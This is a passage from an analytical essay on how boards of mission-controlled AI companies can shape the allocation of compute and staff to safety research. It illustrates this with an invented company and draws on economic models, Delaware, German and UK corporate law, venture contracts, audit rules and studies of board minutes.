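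If directors repeatedly overrode management's objections and changed the split of chips or staff, without first replacing the managers, that would be evidence against this prediction. A mission-controlled board that could neither dismiss a chief executive nor stop a release would also be evidence against it, because the theory expects the board to control those decisions. An absence of vetoes is weaker evidence, because the threat of a veto can deter managers from proposing what the board would reject.

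### Prediction 2: executives, pay and reports

Directors who can't follow weekly decisions can still choose the person who makes them. This choice may matter more in a nonprofit than in an ordinary company. Glaeser argues that competition and shareholders push profit-seeking firms towards whatever method makes the most money, whereas nonprofits are freer to follow the "quirky preferences" of their chief executives. He therefore expects nonprofits to differ more from one another and to change more over time. A mission-controlled company with investors probably falls between the two.

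The other two routes are pay and reports. The directors could refuse to tie the chief executive's bonus to release dates. They could also require someone outside the research departments to send the board a monthly table of chip use by team. The trust would not need to understand the research to ask for it. In the invented company, the April table would have shown 3,000 chips missing from safety research about 22 weeks before the researchers got them back.

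This prediction would look wrong if allocation changed substantially soon after new directors arrived while the executives, their pay and their reports stayed the same, or if boards changed all three and allocation hardly moved. Timing alone can mislead, though. A company may change its chief executive and its research priorities in the same month because a competitor has overtaken it, without any involvement from the trust.

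### Prediction 3: directors without a stake

Glaeser points out that members of a nonprofit board can't sell their control rights, so they own no asset whose value rises when the organisation does well. They also don't usually answer to anyone outside it. According to *Agents Without Principals*, an organisation with no shareholders demanding profits may become inefficient, or it may use income from one activity to subsidise another that its patrons would not willingly fund if they could observe it.

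In a mission-controlled company, such a subsidy may be the goal. A trust concerned with safety might want product revenue to pay for research that earns nothing. But the freedom that allows this research also allows an executive's pet project, and directors need to know a lot about both to tell them apart.

The prediction is tentative because ordinary outside directors often have little money at stake either. Fama and Jensen think that reputation motivates them. Most are senior managers elsewhere, and a board seat lets them show that they are good at controlling decisions. Their reputations suffer when control fails badly enough for an outsider to take over the company. Without takeovers, a director of a mission-controlled company is less likely to have her reputation damaged this way, although a public scandal could have much the same effect. She may also believe in the mission, or have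 given up a good deal to serve it.

A financial stake also affects what directors look for. A director with shares has a strong reason to ask why a new model is late, but much less reason to object when executives borrow chips from safety researchers to finish it. Directors without shares could therefore focus less on costs and more on the mission.

The prediction would be less plausible if directors without a stake questioned management as closely, and dismissed executives for poor results as readily, as directors who hold shares in similar companies. Attendance figures would be weak evidence, since a director can attend every meeting without reading the board papers.

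### Prediction 4: capital and staff

Glaeser models a nonprofit whose manager, representing the board and chief executive together, chooses how much to produce and what kind of product to make. A hospital, for instance, can be more or less oriented towards research. Customers pay less the further the product is from what they want, and employees are happier when it suits their own preferences. A rich organisation can afford to please its employees, but when its income falls, it has to make its product closer to what customers want.

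Better commercial opportunities have a similar effect, even on organisations that are not short of money. Glaeser cites research by Jason Barro, who found that advertising rose most among rich university hospitals and attributed this to the higher returns they got from it.

The invented AI company shows how investors can make a mission more expensive. If total funding stays at $2 billion, choosing Plan B over Plan A raises safety research from $200 million to $400 million and cuts funding for the other teams from $1.8 billion to $1.6 billion. If investors who dislike Plan B put in $400 million less, safety research still gets $400 million, but the other teams get $1.2 billion, which is $600 million less than under Plan A. The investors have no vote on the plan, and the directors can still choose it, but many directors who would accept a $200 million cut to the other teams would refuse a $600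 million cut.

Fama and Jensen describe a stronger version of this power in mutual funds, whose investors can withdraw their money on demand. They call such a withdrawal "a form of partial takeover or liquidation". Investors in an AI company normally can't withdraw what they have already put in, but they can decline to put in more, which matters almost as much if the company needs new money every year.

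Employees with shares have a similar interest in revenue, and they can leave. In Glaeser's account, the employees with the most influence are those who deal directly with the chief executive or can hurt her in the press. Leading AI researchers can probably do both. Because a nonprofit can't give such people a share of its profits, they press for other things, such as freedom to choose their own research. A company can give them shares, and then slower growth costs them money.

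A mission-controlled company could disprove this prediction by giving more of its chips and staff to work without commercial value than a comparable investor-controlled rival does. It would need to keep doing so when money is tight, because doing so only during a boom would be weak evidence against the prediction.

### Influence without orders

These predictions may underestimate the effect of mission control, which could change how the company allocates resources even if the directors never altered a budget. It may attract people who share the mission, discourage executives from making decisions that could get them dismissed, and reduce pressure on the company to produce quick returns.

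Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model the first of these effects. An agent works on a project that succeeds with probability *e*, which is also her level of effort and costs her *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the principal. It is worth θ to the agent because she cares about the mission, and the principal can add a bonus *b*. She therefore chooses

*e* = *b* + θ.

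Leaving aside the agent's fixed wage, the principal wants to maximise (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). If the agent has no attractive offers elsewhere, the best bonus for the principal is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the agent values success more than the principal does.

Suppose π is 0.6. An agent who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while one with θ = 0.3 needs half that bonus and succeeds 45% of the time. The principal's expected payoff before the fixed wage rises from 0.09 to about 0.20, without anyone giving the agent orders or inspecting the agent's work. In the invented company, a chief executive who cared about the mission might have sent Plan B to the board without being asked.

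Besley and Ghatak also suggest why formal control might help to attract such people. Recruits are less willing to join if they fear that the founder will later abandon the mission, and a board of trustees that protects the mission makes abandonment less likely. Hansmann makes a similar argument about donors. On this view, a trust that never intervenes could still change how a company uses its chips by affecting who agrees to work there. This seems to me the best argument against judging mission control by the interventions recorded in board minutes.

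However, competing employers can undo part of the effect of matching people to a mission. Suppose a profit-seeking rival values success at 0.7 and has to compete so hard for staff that the staff capture all the gains. The mission-minded agent's bonus then has to rise from 0.15 to 0.4. She works harder, but the principal's payoff falls to 0.14. Paying the bonus in shares also gives her a reason to care about revenue.

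People who share a mission can also disagree about what it requires. Besley and Ghatak give the example of doctors who differ over the right way to treat patients. Similarly, two AI researchers could both sincerely support the trust, while one thinks that safety requires more testing and the other thinks that it requires building the most advanced model before a less careful competitor does. Besley and Ghatak add that close agreement can make an organisation conservative. Directors who later want to allocate resources differently may therefore meet resistance from the people the mission attracted.

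Fama and Jensen knew of only one donation-funded nonprofit that had no board of important donors with real control, the Roman Catholic Church. They argued that priests' vows, and training that is of little use in other jobs, partly protect donors in place of such a board. Neither protection applies to AI researchers, who take no such vows and whose skills are in demand elsewhere.

Fear of dismissal could influence even executives who don't care about the mission. Suppose the chief executive values her job at $50 million and would give up $5 million to get Plan A instead of Plan B. She will choose Plan B if Plan A raises her risk of dismissal by more than 10 percentage points. If the directors would discover 10% of the time that she had chosen Plan A, and would dismiss her in half of those cases, the added risk is 5 points and she chooses Plan A. If better reports let them discover it 30%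 of the time, the added risk is 15 points and she chooses Plan B. The threat can work without the directors ever carrying it out, but only if they are likely enough to find out and she believes they could dismiss her without losing the staff and investors the company depends on.

The argument about quick returns is harder to assess. Fama and Jensen regard share prices and takeovers as useful discipline. In their account, a share price reflects future earnings as well as current ones, so shareholders should welcome a project that pays off well in ten years. Someone who thinks investors are impatient will see more value in protecting a company from market pressure. The dispute hardly matters for a project that will never pay investors, because even patient shareholders would object to it. Mission control can protect such a project from shareholders, who elect an ordinary board. The benefit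 is smaller for a company without publicly traded shares, because it has no daily share price or hostile bidders to worry about. The pressure on it comes mainly from the next round of fundraising, and a trust can do little about that.

A simple comparison of mission-controlled companies with others won't show how much these effects matter, because founders who care about safety may both create a trust and hire people who agree with them, and those people might have come without the trust. A change of control at a company whose founders and staff stay would be more informative. If a trust gained a majority of the board and more chips went to safety research within a year, with the same executives, pay and reports, fear of dismissal would be a plausible explanation. If a trust lost its majority and the allocation of chips stayed the same for several years, its formal control probably mattered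 less than the people already working there.

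## Laws and contracts that give boards a say over budgets

In the hypothetical AI company, the chief executive decided which plan the directors saw, and executives moved chips between teams without asking the board. No American law required either practice. Some countries bar directors from managing the company, but in others the division of work between directors and executives is mostly habit, and a charter, a contract or a board resolution can change it.

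### Delaware, Germany and Britain

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* says a company's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", so directors can manage the company themselves or leave the work to executives. The section doesn't mention budgets. The bylaws or a board resolution set officers' duties, so the invented company's directors could have resolved that nobody may move more than 1,000 chips between teams without their approval. They could also have let a committee of three directors approve research spending. The statute allows a committee to exercise almost all of the board's authority, but not to change the bylaws or approve matters on which shareholders must vote.

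The same statute makes it fairly safe for directors to know little. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A court would probably not hold a director liable for approving Plan A because the finance chief's paper recommended it, even though the paper left out Plan B.

German law separates oversight from management much more strictly. A German stock corporation has two boards, and nobody may sit on both. As Daimler Truck explains of its own structure, the board of management runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints, dismisses and supervises the managers. Under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility", in the English translation published by juris, a legal database. Section 111(4) forbids the company to transfer management to the supervisory board,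 so the supervisory board could not adopt Plan B even if all its members preferred it.

Section 111(4) also requires the bylaws or the supervisory board to list types of transactions that need the board's consent, which the board can refuse. If it does, managers may take the matter to the shareholders, who can override the refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast. The bylaws cannot raise that threshold. A list that included every contract above €100 million would have covered the invented company's $1.4 billion chip rental, but not the loan of chips to another team, because the company had already rented those chips.

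German supervisory boards have stronger rights to information than Delaware's statute gives outside directors. At least once a year, managers must report on the policy they intend to pursue, including financial, investment and staff planning, and explain any departures from earlier targets. They must report every quarter on the course of business. Any member of the supervisory board can demand a further report, which goes to the whole board. The board can also inspect the books or hire experts to do so. These rights partly address Adams and Ferreira's worry that a chief executive will tell a demanding board less. But the annual planning report covers what managers intend to do, and they never intended to carry out Plan B, so a member would have had to ask about it.

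German law would also make it harder for a trust to hold a company to its mission. The bylaws can give particular shareholders the right to appoint supervisory board members directly, but only up to a third of the seats that represent shareholders. A trust that wanted to choose a majority would need enough votes to elect the rest of that majority.

In Britain, directors get their authority mainly from the company's articles, which set out its internal rules. The standard articles under the Companies Act 2006 make directors responsible for managing the business but let shareholders instruct them by a three-quarters vote. Boards keep a list of decisions they will not delegate. *Matters reserved for the board*, published by the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body for company secretaries, explains that the board controls the business but leaves daily responsibility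 to executives, and that the list makes clear where this delegation stops. It quotes the UK Corporate Governance Code as calling for a formal schedule of this kind. Listed companies must follow the Code or explain why they have not.

The annual budget regularly appears on these lists. Mitie's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025), from a company that runs buildings for other organisations, includes the annual budget and capital expenditure. Headlam's *Matters reserved for the board*, from a flooring distributor, adds forecasts. Much smaller bodies do the same. Unipol's *Matters which the board will reserve to itself*, from a student-housing charity, lists the annual operating budget and, separately, major capital projects. SES Water's *Matters reserved for the board* (2023) also makes the board of a water company responsible for ensuring that managers have the money and other resources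 to meet its objectives.

The lists also separate proposing from approving. Under Wikimedia UK's *Matters reserved for the Board*, the chief executive drafts the charity's strategic aims and the board approves them. Such lists give a British board a clearer right to approve the budget than section 141 gives a Delaware board, but the British board still chooses from what management proposes.

One common phrase could give boards a say later in the year. Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Schedule of Matters Reserved* (2023) requires the institute's own board to approve its budgets and "any material changes to them". Whether the March chip loan was material depends on which budget it is compared with. It was worth $42 million, about 2% of the invented company's research budget but 21% of its safety research budget. If the schedule set a percentage limit for each line of the budget,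 the executives would have had to ask the board before the loan grew that large. Without such limits, they would judge for themselves whether their own loan was material.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware's courts have added one duty that directors cannot delegate. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. In approving a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it.

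Courts dismissed most such claims before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board's minutes did not show that the directors had heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only food.

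Two years later, the Court of Chancery let a similar suit against Boeing's directors proceed. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors learned about safety only when managers chose to raise it. The case settled for $237.5 million. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so neither court found that the directors had breached their duty.

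Model safety is probably as central to an AI company as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. Its directors would be wise to make a committee responsible for safety and to require regular reports, and a director who wanted the monthly table of chip use could cite *Marchand* in asking for it. The duty gives the board a way to get information without depending on the chief executive's goodwill, which would be a substantial gain in many of the formal models.

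It doesn't specify what the board must do with the information. In a 2009 case, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have stopped the bank from taking too much risk on subprime mortgages, because judging business risk is the directors' job. The State of Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes this deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. If the invented company's directors had read in April that the safety researchers had lost 3,000 chips, and decided that the new model mattered more, they would almost certainly have met their duty. They would be more likely to be held liable if they did nothing after reports showed that the company was breaking a safety law.

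Shareholders also usually sue to enforce this duty only after a disaster, and they need board minutes or similar records to show what the directors failed to ask. A well-advised board can protect itself by creating a committee and recording that it met, even if the committee changes nothing.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware introduced this corporate form in 2013, under sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law. The statute doesn't rank these interests or assign any of them a share of the budget. A director meets the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Choosing either Plan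 A or Plan B would easily meet this standard.

Very few people can challenge such a decision in court. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If the invented company were unlisted and worth $50 billion, they would need about $1 billion of stock. A member of the public harmed by its models could not sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the directors had to consider her interests. A trust whose only holding was one special share probably could not sue either, although it could replace the directors.

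The company must also send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statute doesn't require it to publish the statement, though the charter or bylaws may. A general account of progress towards the mission, which may come only every two years, would not reveal a six-month loan of chips. The public benefit form gives directors legal protection if investors object to their spending more on the mission, but it does little to make them spend more.

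### Investors who must approve the budget

Venture investors, who buy stakes in young private companies, usually prefer written terms to general duties. Many American deals start from the National Venture Capital Association's *Model IRA* (2025), a template for investors' rights agreements. Under the template, the company prepares a budget and business plan for the coming year, broken down by month. The board may revise the budget and must approve it, and the company then sends it to the major investors. An optional clause requires the company to compare its actual results with the budget at year-end and explain any material differences.

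This makes the customary annual ratification of the budget a contractual obligation, but the timing is looser in practice. According to a footnote in the template, boards often receive the budget after the new year has started, when the company is already spending. The budget also only has to include balance sheets, income statements and statements of cash flow, so a company can satisfy the clause without mentioning any research projects.

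Investors often add a right to block certain decisions. They usually hold preferred stock, which has priority over common stock when a company pays out money and may let them elect one or more "preferred directors". *NVCA investor rights agreement*, a guide to the template by the law firm Nixon Peabody, lists actions that require these directors' consent among the common provisions. Investors with enough bargaining power can add the annual budget to those actions, or require their own consent as shareholders. Management still writes the proposed budget, and the investor accepts or refuses it based on whatever information the information clauses provide.

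The effect of rejecting a budget depends on what happens next. Suppose a trust has a consent right over the invented company's budget, and the contract keeps last year's budget in force until the parties agree on a new one. Last year's total was $1.5 billion, including $150 million for safety research. If the trust rejects Plan A because it gives safety research only $200 million, safety research gets $150 million instead. But the other teams get $450 million less than they would under Plan A, so the chief executive has a strong reason to offer a compromise, and the trust might get $300 million for safety research by holding out for a few weeks. The consent right here is a bargaining tool that works best for the side that can wait longer.

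For a while it was unclear how far Delaware companies could go in giving up such rights by contract. In 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that its board would need written consent from its founder, Ken Moelis, for eighteen kinds of decision. These included adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers, and borrowing more than $20 million. By 2024 he held about 40% of the votes, and the agreement was still in force. A pension fund that owned shares challenged it in the Court of Chancery.

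Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that the eighteen consent rights together breached section 141(a), because the board could do almost nothing important unless the founder agreed. The contract existed to govern the company from within, unlike an ordinary commercial contract, such as a loan that restricts dividends, which raised no such problem. Quoting the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, the vice chancellor wrote that "the power to review is the power to decide," and he compared the directors to a management team proposing options for someone else to approve.

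That line is too strong as a general account of authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, someone who reviews proposals without knowing the alternatives mostly approves them. But Moelis was chief executive and chairman as well as founder, so he knew the alternatives as well as anyone. A trust that held the same eighteen rights but relied on a quarterly board paper for information would have the same formal authority and much less real authority.

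Laster did not decide whether a consent right over the budget alone would have been lawful, because he considered the eighteen rights only as a group. He added that the founder could have got most of what he wanted through the company's charter, perhaps with a single "golden share" carrying special voting rights. Section 141(a) allows a charter to transfer the board's powers but does not allow a private agreement to do so. After the ruling, the same rights could therefore be valid in a mission-controlled company's charter and invalid in a contract.

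Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the state's corporation law, which lets a board grant shareholders such rights by contract (Saul Ewing, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*). The new section did not apply to the pending Moelis case, so the appeal went ahead. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late, nine years after the agreement (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

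The judges reached that result by distinguishing void contracts, which can never take effect, from voidable ones, which can operate until somebody successfully challenges them (Bloomberg Government, *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*). Since the company could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter, the agreement was at most voidable, and a long delay could defeat the challenge. The court did not decide whether the consent rights had breached section 141(a).

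Section 122(18) makes that question much less important for a company signing such an agreement now. A Delaware company can give a shareholder, including a trust that holds shares, a contractual right to approve its annual budget. The right would still cover only what is defined as a budget in the contract.

### Audit, where boards control the money

Boards have closer control over spending on audits. An outside auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they are reliable. In many companies, managers used to choose the auditor and negotiate its fee, which gave the auditor a reason not to upset the people whose figures it was checking. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 makes a listed company's audit committee, which must consist of independent directors, directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing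 the auditor.

The section also requires the company to provide appropriate funding, in an amount the audit committee determines, for the auditor and any lawyers or other advisers the committee hires. The audit firm proposes the scope of its work and a fee, the committee approves them, and the company pays. The chief executive can object to the fee but cannot cut it. The auditor reports directly to the committee, so the directors learn about disputes over the accounts from someone the chief executive doesn't employ.

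Part-time directors may still follow the finance chief's advice on which firm to hire. The auditors spend much more time with the finance staff than with the committee, and depend on those staff for documents and explanations. A committee that controls the fee can also get a poor audit if it doesn't notice that the firm has stopped asking difficult questions. Section 301 covers only listed companies, so a private AI company would have a similar arrangement only if it chose to adopt one.

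Internal audit is closer to a research team, because its staff work for the company. They test the company's controls, from payments to computer security. The *Global Internal Audit Standards*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, require the head of internal audit to draw up a plan and a budget, seek the board's approval for the budget, and tell the board what effect any shortage of money or staff will have. The standards also call for the head of internal audit to report directly to the board, and for the board to authorise that person's appointment and removal.

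German law has a related rule for companies that must have an audit committee. Each committee member can, through the chair, get information directly from the heads of the units that deal with the committee's work, such as accounting and risk control, so the chief executive is not the only source. The committee must tell the management board when it has done this.

These rules fix the weakness in the story of Plan B. The head of internal audit can take her budget request to the directors without going through the chief executive, and she has a professional duty to explain what a smaller budget would leave unchecked. But she is still an employee, and her prospects may depend on executives whose departments she examines. The standards are professional rules without the force of law, and they call for boards to work with senior management on resources. She may agree on a modest figure with the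 finance chief first and then present it to the board as enough.

### Could a board fund research in the same way?

This kind of control is practical for audit partly because audit costs little compared with the rest of the business, so directors can be generous without upsetting the company's plans. A $10 million audit would equal 0.5% of the invented company's $2 billion research budget, while safety research takes 10% even under Plan A. Audit also has professional standards, which give directors some basis for judging whether a plan is adequate. And an extra month of auditing rarely takes people or equipment away from a new product.

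Another reason to give directors control over audit is that auditors check the managers who would otherwise set the audit budget. Testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour also checks managers, since the results may delay a release that executives want. A board could hire outside testers through a committee, pay them from a fund that executives can't reduce, and receive their reports directly. Standards for such tests are much newer than accounting rules, so directors would find it harder to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. But they could compare proposals from several firms and ask each firm what it had left out.

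Longer-term safety research fits the model less well. No professional body can tell directors whether $200 million is enough to understand how an AI model produces its outputs, or whether $400 million would yield twice the insight. The researchers may need the newest models, which other teams build, and they compete with those teams for chips and a small number of experienced people. A committee could approve their budget every year and the programme could still lose its best staff to product research.

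Suppose a board committee rented the safety team's 5,000 chips under a separate contract, for $140 million a year, and required its own consent before another team could use them. The executives would then have needed the committee's consent to make the March loan. But if the researchers had no use for the chips for four weeks and the committee was slow to release them, the company would waste nearly $11 million. The committee would need someone who could tell whether the chips were being used productively, preferably someone who did not report to the chief executive. Donors face a similar problem when they restrict a gift to one purpose, because the restriction holds even after the money would do more good elsewhere.

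The internal auditor's duty to report a shortage would be easier to apply to AI companies. A board could require the head of safety research to submit her original request in writing each autumn, before the chief executive settles on a plan, and to list the experiments she would drop at each lower level of funding. The directors would still have to decide whether those experiments mattered. But if the team asked for $400 million and the chief executive recommended half, the directors would know the original figure in December, and the chief executive would have to explain the cut.

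## Board minutes and field studies of how money is allocated

Laws and contracts can give directors a right to approve the budget, but researchers can rarely observe how directors use it because board meetings are private. Most studies therefore rely on public facts, such as how many outside directors a company has or when its chief executive left. A few researchers have gathered more direct evidence by reading minutes, interviewing directors, or following investment projects through a company before they reached the board.

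### Eleven Israeli companies

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) analysed the complete minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The government owned nine of them outright and about half of each of the other two. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009. They recorded what everyone said at 155 board meetings, and at 247 committee meetings for nine of the companies.

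Israeli law makes these boards responsible for the budget and for choosing the chief executive, who cannot be a director but attended nearly every meeting. Ministers appoint the directors. Most earned $185 to $350 a meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. Like directors chosen by a trust, they might have had little financial stake in the results, though the law required their companies to operate like any other business.

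Schwartz-Ziv sorted the minutes by hand into 2,459 items. For each one she recorded the topic, whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, whether it had at least two options, and whether it voted as the chief executive proposed. She also recorded when directors asked for more information or took an initiative. A minor initiative was a small change to a proposal, such as revising the details of a lease. In a major initiative, directors helped work out what the company should do, as when one board spent two meetings on which employees should get company cars and then wrote a new policy. She labelled each topic either supervisory, such as audit, or managerial, such as a business project. Confidentiality rules kept anyone else from coding the minutes, so nobody independently checked the borderline cases.

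At the average company, 67% of the items in board meetings were supervisory. The board had only one option in 99% of its decisions, asked for more information on 8% of items, and took an initiative on 8.1%. Directors asked for information, took an initiative, or voted against at least part of what the chief executive wanted on 19% of all items. Because a typical meeting covered about six items, they did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings.

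The abstract of the 2011 working paper also says that boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. The paper's text and tables put that figure at 2.5%, and 3.3% is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The journal version, *What do boards really do?* (2013), uses 2.5% in its abstract and otherwise reports the same results, with 67% changed to "approximately two-thirds". It gives the number of companies as eleven, whereas *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a digest from NBER, the research organisation that issued the working paper, gives nine.

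A second error is in the working paper's count of updates and decisions. It reports that boards heard 1,422 updates and made 1,037 decisions, but its introduction reverses these numbers, and the percentages for individual topics fit only the introduction's version. Decisions therefore probably made up 58% of all items.

The supervisory share is also a poor measure of decision control. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted budgets and the hiring and firing of executives as managerial, but in Fama and Jensen's scheme the board approves budgets and chooses executives. Reclassifying those 174 items as supervisory raises the supervisory share of all items from 69% to 76%. Then excluding 229 formalities, in which directors approved old minutes or chose someone to chair the meeting, lowers it to 74%.

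The breakdown by topic is more useful for a question about resources.

| Topic | Items | Board asked for more information | Board took an initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 106 | 17% | 9% |
| Business projects | 174 | 14% | 9% |
| Investment and finance | 118 | 8% | 8% |
| Strategy | 15 | 27% | 20% |
| Hiring and firing executives | 68 | 0% | 37% |
| Audit | 273 | 26% | 16% |
| All topics | 2,459 | 11% | 9% |

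Budgets made up only 4% of the items, and strategy came up only 15 times in a year across eleven companies. Directors took the initiative most often in hiring and firing executives, which fits the prediction that boards affect resource allocation mainly through the people they appoint. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because choosing the chief executive is the board's own job, so directors would be expected to take the initiative there anyway.

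The lack of alternatives closely matches the story of Plan B. Even the company that offered its directors the most choice gave them two or more options in fewer than 5% of decisions. In one case, a chief executive had to replace a major strategic partner. He told the board about the candidates while he negotiated with them, then picked one and explained his choice. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

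Directors were partly responsible for this. Some asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management's recommendation as well. In one company, people disagreed about assumptions that greatly affected the accounts, and management asked the board to choose between two sets. The directors told everyone to agree on one, and made the choice themselves only after the dispute had dragged on for months. If the invented company's chief executive had sent her directors both Plan A and Plan B, they might have sent them back and asked which she preferred.

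Boards took more initiative when the company had no chief executive. Directors requested information and disagreed with the chief executive more often in committees than in full board meetings. Boards with a larger share of outside directors took fewer initiatives and made fewer requests for information. This gives some support to Fama and Jensen's case for having insiders on the board, although the insiders included civil servants as well as company employees. The sample had only eleven companies, so one or two unusual boards could account for any of these patterns.

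### Why boards rarely vote no

These boards refused all or part of a proposal in about 2.5% of decisions. The rate was 1% on business matters such as projects and strategy, or about two of 192 votes. It was 4.5% on financial matters, including budgets, and also 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Excluding formalities raises the overall rate only to about 3%.

Such a low rate could come from passive directors or, as in the models of vetoes, from executives who don't propose what the board would refuse. Suppose two companies each put 40 proposals to their boards in a year. At the first, the directors read very little and refuse one proposal because it annoys them. At the second, the directors would have refused ten of the first drafts, but the executives anticipated nine of those refusals and rewrote the proposals. Both companies' minutes record 39 approvals and one refusal, although the second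 board changed a quarter of what management planned to do.

The minutes show that directors can approve a budget they object to. At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed annual budget needed large cuts. One board told its chief executive to draw up another, and discussed some of the cuts in detail. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference in his budget came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors backed down and approved it, so the study counts that vote as agreement. They had the formal authority to refuse and knew enough to want to, but were unwilling to risk losing him.

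Votes also don't show how closely directors examined a proposal. At two large companies, management asked the board to approve an expensive early retirement plan. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining which costs it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave a detailed breakdown, but his directors still wanted to know who would qualify and which professions the company would hire from instead. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting answers.

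Directors also often argued with one another during the discussion, but many of those in the minority then voted with the majority. Vincent Warther's model of boards, which Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach compare with their results, explains this by the risk that a director who openly opposes the chief executive will lose her seat. She therefore tries to avoid a split vote even if she thinks the project is poor.

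A change of chief executive could help distinguish passive boards from boards whose executives have learned what to avoid. A newcomer doesn't yet know what the directors will refuse, so if the directors have firm limits, refusals should rise for a while and then fall as the newcomer learns them. If the directors approve everything, refusals should stay rare. The arrival of new directors would be a similar test, as long as they don't tell the executives what they want before the first vote.

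### What the minutes leave out

Even these unusually full minutes don't record what directors and the chief executive say to each other outside the boardroom. They also can't show whether directors received all the information they asked for, because managers often supply it between meetings.

The conversations missing from the minutes can be about the most important decision a board makes, which is whether to replace the chief executive. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year. In at least two cases the board had pushed the chief executive out, but the departure could have looked voluntary from outside. One of these chief executives was good at launching projects and finding money for them, but worse at daily operations. He stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they deteriorated. The directors took many months to agree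 that he was the wrong person. Some of them told him so, and he found a well-paid job elsewhere. The company announced that he had accepted a new position and thanked him for his contribution. The researchers had to interview directors as well as read the minutes to piece this together.

Most companies' minutes probably reveal much less. Strine (2024), in *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes*, explains that Delaware courts give more weight to minutes that thoroughly and consistently record why a board made its decision, so Delaware boards have good reason to record careful deliberation. In Italy, listed companies must publish the minutes when the board votes on matters that could affect the share price. Bonini used these minutes to study directors' discussions and votes in *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*. Directors who know that investors will read the minutes may prefer to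 argue outside the meeting.

### What directors tell interviewers

Interviews can cover some of what happens between meetings, but interview studies have described boards very differently. Myles Mace's *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) was the most dismissive. According to Henke's *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning* (1986), Mace found that the typical American board took no part in setting objectives, strategies and policies. He also found that directors seldom asked searching questions. Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver's *Pawns or Potentates* (1989) found that American boards were important in a crisis but less engaged in normal times.

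British studies from around 2000 found directors to be more influential. McNulty and Pettigrew (1999), in *Strategist on the Board*, drew on interviews with 108 company directors and concluded that part-time board members do more than ratify powerful executives' decisions. They could influence both the ideas in a strategy and the process that produced it, partly through informal conversations between meetings. Stiles (2001), in *The Impact of the Board on Strategy*, combined an in-depth study of 51 directors of British public companies with a survey of 121 company secretaries and four case studies. He found little evidence that managers dominated boards. In his account, boards influence the boundaries of strategy by defining what business the company is in, screening proposals, selecting directors and building confidence.

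Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as influence. If the directors of a toy company have made it clear that they will never approve a move into video games, the executives won't propose one. A researcher looking for boards that write strategy would find no influence at this company, and one reading its minutes would see unanimous approval. Stiles would count the limit the directors set as influence.

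But the studies do conflict on a point of fact. Mace said that the typical board did not set objectives, and setting the definition of a business is hard to distinguish from doing so. Boards may have changed in the thirty years between the two studies, or British boards may always have differed from American ones. McNulty and Pettigrew say that how far directors get involved depends partly on changing ideas about corporate governance and on the company's history and performance.

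Directors may also be exaggerating. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach raise this objection to interview studies in general, since people may have an inflated view of their own contribution. But directors can also understate their role. When Henke studied the boards of more than 225 American companies, most of the chairmen said their boards took no part in strategic planning, and he then found that in practice they did. People asked about "strategy" may apply their own definition of it.

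Directors' ideas about their job also matter. *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards* (Boivie, Withers and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 50 American directors and executives. Some directors thought they were there to protect shareholders and others to support management, but virtually all saw themselves as the executives' strategic partners, and they did not generally expect executives to be opportunistic. A director who thinks this way may regard a quiet phone call as doing her job and a lost vote as a failure, and she has little reason to suspect that a Plan B exists.

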